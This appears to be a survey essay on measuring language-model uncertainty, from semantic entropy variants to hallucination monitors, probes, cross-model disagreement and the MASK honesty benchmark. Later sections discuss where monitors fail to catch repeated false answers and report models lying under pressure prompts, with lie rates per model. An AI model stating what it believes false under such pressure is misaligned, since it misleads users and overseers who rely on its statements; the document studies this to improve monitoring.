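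*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* uses a range of probabilities to judge whether two answers say the same thing. The researchers train five adapters, small sets of extra weights, for one language model, and each adapter gives a probability that the two answers are equivalent. The lowest and highest of the five are the lower and upper probabilities of equivalence. Two answers are "surely" equivalent if the lower probability is at least 0.5 and "possibly" equivalent if the upper probability is at least 0.5. For example, if the adapters give 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the answers are possibly but not surely equivalent.

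This produces a finer grouping, which joins answers only if they are surely equivalent, and a coarser one, which joins them if they are possibly equivalent. For Llama 3.1 8B on CoQA, the finer grouping found an average of 2.98 meanings per question and the coarser one 1.41. On TriviaQA the figures were 3.80 and 1.01, so the coarser grouping usually put all the answers to a question in one group. One reason is that it merges chains of possible matches. If "Paris" might match "France" and "France" might match "Lyon", all three go into one group.

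The system also computes lower and upper probabilities for each meaning, and gives a single answer only if its lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every rival. Suppose one adapter gives Paris 0.7 and Lyon 0.2, another gives Paris 0.6 and Lyon 0.3, and each leaves 0.1 for answers it hasn't written out. The lower probability of Paris is 0.6. The upper probability of Lyon is 0.4, because the missing 0.1 could all belong to Lyon, so the system answers "Paris". But if one adapter treats "Paris" and "the city of Paris" as the same and the other doesn't, the finer grouping splits the probability of Paris between the two wordings. With an even split, the lower probability of each wording is at most 0.35, and the system returns both wordings and Lyon.

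So doubt about whether answers mean the same thing makes the system more cautious. But that doubt doesn't fully carry over into the decision, because the system uses the coarser grouping only as a diagnostic. The system also still uses a cut-off of 0.5 for equivalence.

With Gemma 2 9B, the credal score reached AUROCs of 0.84 on CoQA, 0.85 on TriviaQA with a source passage and 0.83 without one. Semantic entropy with NLI groups reached 0.71, 0.81 and 0.72 in the same three settings. But an entropy computed from the adapters' averaged token probabilities, with no comparison of meanings, reached 0.81, 0.85 and 0.78. Semantic entropy used the original model, which lacked the adapters' extra training on the same kinds of question. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the adapters rather than from how the credal score treats answers that mean the same thing.

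*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence theory, which can assign probability to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. In a made-up example, 0.6 goes to "Paris", 0.2 to "some French city", 0.1 to "Rome", and 0.1 to "any answer at all" to cover answers the sample may have missed. The support for Paris is then between 0.6 and 0.9. This method treats "some French city" as a vague answer that includes "Paris", whereas grouping has to count the two as either the same or different. It also allows for unseen meanings, which ordinary semantic entropy leaves out. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues report significantly better performance than earlier methods, but a program still has to judge how the observed answers are related.

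### How bad would the wrong answer be?

*On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (Wang and Holmes, 2024) argues that equivalence is sometimes the wrong relation to measure. A model may give the same answer on every run but support it with different facts. Few of its replies then entail one another, so semantic entropy is high despite the model's certainty about the answer. In other tasks, equivalence ignores differences that matter, such as style. If a user asks for a formal letter, a casual one with the same meaning is a failure.

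They start instead from what the user wants. The user states a loss r(a, b), which is how bad it is to receive answer a when b was right. The uncertainty is the smallest expected loss that any available answer can achieve:

U = min over a of Σ P(b | x) r(a, b),

where the sum runs over the possible answers b, and the model's own probabilities stand in for the unknown truth.

Suppose we ask a model ten times to name a drug for high blood pressure, and it answers lisinopril five times, enalapril four times and amlodipine once. Amlodipine belongs to a different class from the other two.

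| Loss if another answer was right | Best answer | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in the same class, 1 in another | Lisinopril or enalapril | 0.10 |
| 0.2 in the same class, 1 in another | Lisinopril | 0.18 |
| 1 for any other drug | Lisinopril | 0.50 |

The student and the pharmacist can get different scores from the same ten answers, each for a stated reason. Transitivity isn't needed, because the answers aren't grouped. The loss doesn't have to be symmetric. If a patient asks whether two drugs are safe together, a false "yes" might have a loss of 10 and a false "no" a loss of only 1. With eight answers of "yes" and two of "no", replying "yes" has an expected loss of 2 and replying "no" has an expected loss of 0.8, so "no" is the better reply even though most of the answers were "yes".

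Semantic entropy is the special case of smallest expected loss in which the reply is a set of probabilities for the meaning groups and the loss is −ln of the probability given to the right group. Few users have that loss in mind. Someone who only cares whether a single answer is right would use 1 minus the share of the largest group. With ten answers, this is 0.5 both for two groups of five and for one group of five plus five groups of one, but the entropies are 0.69 and 1.50.

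This approach also allows a direct test of calibration. On questions where the model's expected loss is 0.3, the actual loss should also average 0.3. Wang and Holmes tested this on five question sets and found that the expected loss was generally better calibrated than P(True) or the model's stated confidence, except on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. They acknowledge that the expected loss had an advantage, because only it used the measure of quality by which the answers were marked. They did not compare its AUROC with that of semantic entropy.

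In a translation experiment, they also estimated how much of the model's expected loss more information could remove, by having the model invent extra example translations and measuring how much these reduced the loss. This helps separate ignorance from harmless variety, because good translations of a sentence will still differ however much the model learns. Sending the sentences with the most removable loss to a more compute-intensive system with 128 examples improved translations more than choosing sentences at random. In five of six tests, this method also usually beat choosing by total uncertainty.

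But someone has to choose a loss for free text. In the question-answering tests, GPT-4o-mini rated how consistent two answers were, so a language model was again judging sameness. The choice of loss also affects the reply, since *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) finds that a different measure of quality can considerably change which answer ranks best.

*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) makes the loss easier to specify by first converting each answer into a form that suits the task, such as a category, a set or a graph of facts. For questions with several right answers, it uses sets, and the loss is the number of items that are in one set but not the other. Suppose a model is asked where someone has lived. If it answers "Paris and Lyon" six times and "Paris" four times, the smallest expected loss is 0.4.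 If it answers "Paris" six times and "Lyon" four times, the smallest expected loss rises to 0.8, because the two answers have no items in common. Semantic entropy is 0.67 in both cases.

They tested four models with 20 samples per question. Their score predicted answer quality better than the other methods, including semantic entropy and kernel language entropy, on four of five kinds of task. On trivia questions with one right answer, it was only competitive with them. This fits the theory, because with a loss of 0 or 1 the method reduces to counting answers in groups. Part of the advantage on the other tasks is to be expected, because the score often used the same distance that was used to measure answer quality.

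Tomov and colleagues also prove that the smallest expected loss can't exceed the average distance between the model's answers and the true one. A high score therefore guarantees that the answers are, on average, far from the truth, but they can be far from it even when the score is low. The conversion step also requires a judgement of equivalence, because a program has to recognise that "Paris" and "the French capital" belong to the same category before it can compute any distance.

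### Fixing the meanings in advance

In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), Matthew Dixon proposes to make that step explicit and test it. He defines a "semantic map", fixed before the test, that links phrases to a short list of states that matter for a decision. In his example, "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" both mean that a patient's case is urgent. With one prompt, a model gives these phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15. With a reworded prompt that contains the same information, it gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The more likely of the two phrases changes, but the total probability of "urgent" stays at 0.60.

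That 0.60 is still a probability of words. Dixon uses cases with a known reference probability to learn how the word totals relate to the probabilities of the states, then checks the result on new cases. In the example, the 0.60 might correspond to a probability of 0.51 that the case is urgent. Phrases that fit none of the listed states stay in a separate category instead of going into the nearest group.

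Dixon tested the approach with two models, on financial text based on Federal Reserve data and on simulated cases where the exact probabilities were known. It did better than the probabilities the models stated when asked, and the results stayed largely stable under paraphrase. The order of the evidence still affected them, although it shouldn't have. He compared his estimates with stated probabilities and not with semantic entropy, so the tests don't show whether a fixed map detects wrong answers better than grouping does.

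Whoever builds the map still has to decide openly which phrases mean the same thing. A hospital where "escalation" means calling a senior doctor at once, and "review" means a visit within the hour, could assign the phrases to different states and rerun the tests. The method requires a short list of states and enough cases with reference probabilities, which is realistic for sorting patients by urgency but not for a chatbot that takes any question. Dixon recommends that a system abstain or ask for human review when too much of the model's language falls outside the map.

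## What can the score tell someone monitoring for hallucination or dishonesty?

A monitor can use semantic entropy to flag answers that may be arbitrary. It doesn't reliably detect a false answer that the model gives every time, or a statement that conflicts with the model's answer under neutral questioning. All three can look the same to a user who sees one fluent answer, but detecting each requires a different comparison.

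| Problem | Made-up example | Entropy of repeated answers | What to compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary false answer | The model gives a different date of birth on each run | High | Other answers to the same question |
| False answer repeated every time | The model always gives the same popular misconception | 0 | Other models or an outside source |
| Statement the model has reason to think false | A model with instructions to promote a product denies a fault that it describes correctly when asked neutrally | Often 0 | The model's answers to neutral questions |

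Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from errors learned from bad training data, cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They write that their method "does not guarantee factuality" because it doesn't help when a model's outputs are systematically bad. Resampling changes only the random draws, not the model's training or instructions, so an error that comes from those will tend to return on every run.

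A model under pressure may also make a false statement on some runs and a true one on others. The entropy then rises, but the rise doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or knows it and is misstating it.

### Agreement and correctness

In *Position*, whose subtitle calls these methods "Just Unsupervised Clustering", Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that this limit undermines most current measures of uncertainty. A clustering algorithm sorts items into groups without being given the correct groups. One can measure how compact and well separated the groups are, but not whether they match anything in the world. Semantic entropy sorts answers in the same way, so a low score shows only that the model's answers agree. Chen and colleagues are most worried about "confident hallucinations", where a model repeatedly gives the same false answer.

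Hoche and colleagues make the same distinction, and cite an earlier position paper by Hoche and others, *Semantic Uncertainty Measures Disagreement, Not Reliability* (2026). They also want their comparison model to group false answers together when they mean the same thing. A better comparison model can therefore make a repeated error look more certain. A worse one might have flagged the error by accident because it treated different wordings as different answers.

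The argument is convincing for semantic entropy but weaker for some of the other methods Chen and colleagues include. They count P(True), which asks a model whether its own answer is true, as a hidden form of clustering. Their evidence is a plot in which the model's internal states separate into regions of high and low P(True). But the model computes P(True) from those states, so one would expect some separation even if the method did not involve clustering.

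One objection is that an uncertainty score should describe what a model believes, so a model with a firm false belief should get a low score. Chen and colleagues accept that such a score is useful for research but say it is little use as a safeguard. They add that researchers already judge these scores by AUROC, which measures how well the scores predict errors. They seem right about monitoring. The score isn't faulty when it is low for a repeated error, but a monitor who reads it as the probability that an answer is right will be misled.

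A second objection is that agreement predicts correctness well enough, as the AUROC of 0.79 in the *Nature* study suggests. Chen and colleagues reply that easy cases dominate such averages. The arithmetic supports them, because AUROC is an average over the wrong answers. Suppose a share r of the wrong answers are repeated errors that rank no better than chance (0.5), and the rest are confabulations that rank almost perfectly (0.95). Then

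AUROC = 0.5r + 0.95(1 − r),

which equals 0.79 when r is about 0.36. A respectable average could thus hide the fact that the score is useless for a third of the errors.

Different scores also flag different questions. Chen and colleagues ranked Qwen2.5-32B's answers to a set of science questions by semantic entropy, by P(True), and by a score based on a graph of similarities. They report the overlap between two methods as the number of questions both flag divided by the number at least one flags. The figures below convert that overlap to the share of one method's flagged questions that the other also flags.

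| Methods compared | Most uncertain 10% | Most uncertain 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 15% | 37% |
| Semantic entropy and graph score | 24% | 42% |
| Graph score and P(True) | 37% | 58% |
| Two random choices | 10% | 30% |

Semantic entropy and P(True) agree on which answers to flag only slightly more than two random selections would, so a monitor who switched from one to the other would end up reviewing mostly different answers. This low agreement doesn't show which score is wrong, since each may catch errors that the other misses.

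Chen and colleagues recommend testing a score as an alarm by fixing the false alarm rate at a very low level, such as 0.1% of right answers, and measuring what share of wrong answers still sets off the alarm. This is a demanding test for semantic entropy. Each question set in the *Nature* study had 400 questions, too few to measure a rate of one in a thousand. Errors by the judge could also make the target impossible to reach. If the judge wrongly put all ten samples in separate groups for just two in every thousand right answers, those answers would have the highest possible score, so any threshold that raised an alarm would flag them too and exceed the limit.

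*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested eight measures of uncertainty on 12 models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. The measures worked worst where the models were least accurate. Removing the correct option from the list made accuracy collapse but barely changed the uncertainty scores, so someone monitoring only the scores would have seen almost no sign of the drop in accuracy.

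Chen and colleagues' remedy is to use evidence from outside the model. They want researchers to test scores first on code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and to split longer texts into claims to look up in search engines and databases.

### Disagreement between different models

A cheaper source of outside evidence is another model. Models from different companies may make different mistakes, so one model's repeated error might stand out against the answers of others. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measure this with two averages:

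- W is the average dissimilarity between two answers from the monitored model.
- B is the average dissimilarity between an answer from the monitored model and an answer from one of the others.

Dissimilarity is 1 minus the similarity in meaning. The difference

E = B − W

is the disagreement between models that the monitored model's own variation doesn't account for. Hamidieh and colleagues call W aleatoric uncertainty and E epistemic uncertainty, and use their sum as the total. Since W + E = B, the total is simply how much the model disagrees with the others.

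The following made-up cases count two answers as fully similar if they name the same city, and as fully dissimilar otherwise.

| Monitored model | Four other models | W | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Linz" | Always "Linz", "Vienna", "Graz" and "Salzburg" respectively | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always "Linz" | All always "Linz" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Linz" or "Vienna", equally often | The same | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

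Semantic entropy is 0 in the first two rows, but B differs between them. If Linz is wrong, the monitor gets a warning in the first row but not the second.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with seven to nine billion parameters on ten tasks. They used ten answers per question for both scores, all from one model for W and two from each of the five models for B. Average AUROC was higher for B than for W on every task, by 0.15 on HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts), 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. On short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both older models now.

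The most relevant test for repeated errors covered only the 5% of answers with the lowest W, where the models were most consistent. Among these, E was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Some earlier systems consulted a second model only when the first one's answers varied, so they skipped consistent answers, where a second model may help most.

This method's gains were small on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. When a system refused the most uncertain 20% of questions, its accuracy on the rest was 73.0% with B and 75.0% with W. On HotpotQA, B did better, with 69.2% against 66.2%. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gains on TruthfulQA to the variety of acceptable answers. Another possible reason is that models trained on similar text repeat the same misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that models with similar training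 may agree on errors.

They also found that E detected errors better on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72). If the models get different questions right, one model's correct answer will often differ from several others' wrong answers, so E will be high for that correct answer.

Comparing models still requires judging whether their answers mean the same thing, and differences in style may matter more here than between runs of one model. If the monitored model answers in single words and the others in long sentences, a comparison that handles unequal lengths badly will make E high even if every model names the same city. Agreement between separately trained models is better evidence of correctness than agreement between runs of one model, but the models can still agree on a wrong answer.

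### From a grouping error to a false alarm

A monitor usually needs a decision as well as a score. Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination*, built a medical system that makes this decision with a threshold. One program must ask a patient about eight aspects of their symptoms, such as onset and severity, before a model produces five sets of possible diagnoses at a temperature of 0.7. An NLI model puts two diagnoses in one group if it gives entailment a probability of at least 0.7 in both directions. The system computes the entropy of the groups and divides it by the logarithm of the number of groups to get a result between 0 and 1. If the result is above 0.5, the system flags the case to a supervising program, which can send the diagnosis back for revision up to three times.

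Suppose each of the five samples contains a single diagnosis, and three say "myocardial infarction" while two say "heart attack". These are the same condition, so the score should be 0. If the NLI model fails to match them, the score is 0.97 and the system raises a false alarm. Suppose instead that three samples say "viral meningitis" and two say "bacterial meningitis", which needs urgent antibiotics. The score should be 0.97. If the NLI model wrongly merges them, the score is 0 and the system gives no warning that the samples were split between two different conditions.

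The system scales the entropy in a way that makes wrong splits especially harmful. The table compares this scaling with dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, again with one diagnosis per sample.

| Sizes of the groups | Divided by log of number of groups | Divided by log of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 3, 2 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
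| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the system's scaling, any disagreement among the samples pushes the score above the threshold of 0.5, so one wrongly separated diagnosis is enough to trigger an alarm. One dissenting sample, or two that agreed with each other, would not push the score above 0.5 with the other scaling.

The published formula also has a problem when a sample contains several diagnoses, because it pools all the diagnoses before computing their shares. If all five samples list the same two conditions, each condition gets half of the total and the score is 1, the highest possible, even though the samples agree completely. A doctor's list of possible diagnoses usually has several entries, so the formula can score a thorough list as disagreement. Comparing only the leading diagnosis from each sample would avoid this.

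On 150 simulated cases, the full system included the right diagnosis 49.3% of the time, compared with 38.0% for a version without the symptom check or repeated samples. Part of the gain may come from extra guesses, because a match with any diagnosis in the pooled list counted as correct, and five samples can contribute more diagnoses than one. These figures don't measure how often the alarm was right.

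A made-up example shows how much of the monitor's problem comes from the judge. Suppose a model gives 700 right answers, 200 arbitrary wrong answers and 100 wrong answers that it repeats on every run. A judge that makes no errors flags exactly the 200 arbitrary answers. A second judge wrongly splits 5% of the consistent answers and wrongly merges 10% of the arbitrary ones.

| Result | Judge without errors | Judge with errors |
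|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 200 | 220 |
| Right answers flagged | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong answers not flagged | 100 | 115 |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 12.5% | 14.7% |

A better judge would remove the 35 false alarms, but one in eight unflagged answers would still be wrong. In practice, some right answers also vary and some confabulations happen to agree in a small sample, so the threshold adds both false alarms and missed errors.

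### Probes trained on the score

Sampling every answer ten times is expensive for a monitor that runs all day. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train a small program, a probe, to predict semantic entropy from a single answer. The probe reads the model's hidden state, a list of numbers that the model computes internally at each token. Training works as follows:

1. The model answers a question once, and the researchers save a hidden state from that run.
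2. They sample ten more answers, group them by meaning and compute the semantic entropy.
3. They label each question "high" or "low", using the cut-off that keeps the scores within each half as close together as possible.
4. They fit a logistic regression, a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers that they convert into a probability of "high".

Nobody has to mark answers right or wrong to train the probe. Once trained, it needs only one run and can even use the hidden state from just before the answer begins.

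The probes predicted the high and low labels with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and question set. In one check, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although the probe's training data included no such passages.

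Kossen and colleagues also compared these entropy probes with probes trained directly to predict whether an answer is right. On familiar question sets, the two kinds detected errors about equally well. On new question sets, the entropy probes did better by an average of 2 to 11 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100), depending on the model and the length of the answers. The entropy probes did worse than full sampling.

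A probe learns whatever the labels contain, including mistakes by the judge that groups answers by meaning. Kossen and colleagues used the NLI model DeBERTa as the judge for short answers and GPT-3.5 for sentence-length ones. Converting the entropy scores to "high" or "low" labels hides some errors. If the judge wrongly splits equivalent answers and raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33, for example, the label may still be "low". Random errors near the cut-off mostly add noise. But if the judge regularly splits equivalent answers that vary in length, the probe can learn to recognise questions that produce such answers and score them as uncertain. Its AUROC for predicting the labels wouldn't reveal this, because the test labels come from the same judge.

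The probe might also learn shortcuts unrelated to grouping errors. Kossen and colleagues suspect that very high scores on the biomedical questions came partly from recognising yes-or-no questions, which have few possible meanings and so tend to have low entropy. A false answer that the model repeats is also labelled "low", so training on these labels does not directly teach a probe to flag it.

Probes could be useful in systems where one program passes its answer to another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that the next program receives a single answer, whether the alternatives were nearly as likely or much less likely. They found that probes could predict labels based on semantic entropy from hidden states in these systems too. Passing on a signal of uncertainty made the next program less overconfident for every model they tested.

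### Comparing a statement with a belief

Testing for dishonesty instead requires comparing what a model says in one situation with what it says in another. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending someone else to accept it as true. It treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. Under these definitions, a model can be honest but wrong, or hold an accurate belief and still lie.

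The benchmark has about 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a gap to fill, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was {value}". A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to state something false. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six types of these prompts, including inventing statistics, standing by an earlier falsehood and continuing a draft that contains one. The researchers also ask about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions when the proposition calls for a yes-or-no answer. They skip the neutral questions for one of the six types because the prompt itself supplies the facts.

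Ren and colleagues use a language model to convert each answer into a value for the gap, then compare the values with ordinary code. They first considered having a language model decide directly whether the pressured and neutral answers agreed, but found this unreliable. Comparing values makes sameness transitive if the code requires them to be equal, as does grouping answers by the city they name. For numbers, someone still has to decide whether "about 11%" matches 11.4%.

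The poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. The following made-up answers would get these labels.

| Answer under pressure | Neutral answers | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "It was 4%" | 11.4% each time | Lie |
| "Some people say it was low" | 11.4% each time | Evasive, not a lie |
| "It was 4%" | A different figure each time | No belief, not a lie |
| "It was 4%" | 4% each time | Honest but inaccurate |

Under the judge's strict instructions for vague answers, "some people say" doesn't count as taking a position, but "all scientific evidence indicates" does. A mistake here has much the same effect as a grouping error. The judge records a lie the model didn't tell if it reads an evasive answer as a firm false one, and misses a lie if it makes the opposite mistake.

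How evasion is counted also affects the headline score, which is 1 minus the share of examples with a lie. In a made-up case, one model lies on 30 of 100 examples, is honest on 60 and evades 10. Another lies on 30, is honest on 10 and evades 60. Both score 70%, but the first lies in a third of the cases where it takes a clear position, and the second in three quarters. Ren and colleagues therefore also report how often each model was honest, evasive or without a belief.

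Repeated sampling still helps this test separate a lie from a confabulation, though imperfectly. If a model picks between two answers at random, three neutral answers will agree a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³), and the answer under pressure will then differ from them half the time. The test would therefore count one in eight such cases as a lie, although the model had no stable answer. With the two extra questions, the figure falls to about one in 32 if all five answers are independent.

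Ren and colleagues checked the whole procedure by labelling 150 examples by hand and found 86.4% agreement with the automatic result. They also asked GPT-4o, after removing the pressure, whether its earlier answers were true. Leaving out evasive cases, its replies matched the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time. These checks support the measure, but errors of this size could matter when two models have similar scores. In early 2025, models' scores often differed by more, and lie rates among ten well-known models ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

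Accuracy was a poor guide to honesty. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60).

The benchmark covers only explicit false statements, not misleading omissions. Ren and colleagues build an intention to mislead into the situations rather than testing for it separately. They leave out propositions whose truth is subjective or widely debated, so the benchmark can't show whether a model misstates a moral view. Converting an answer into a position would also be much harder for moral views.
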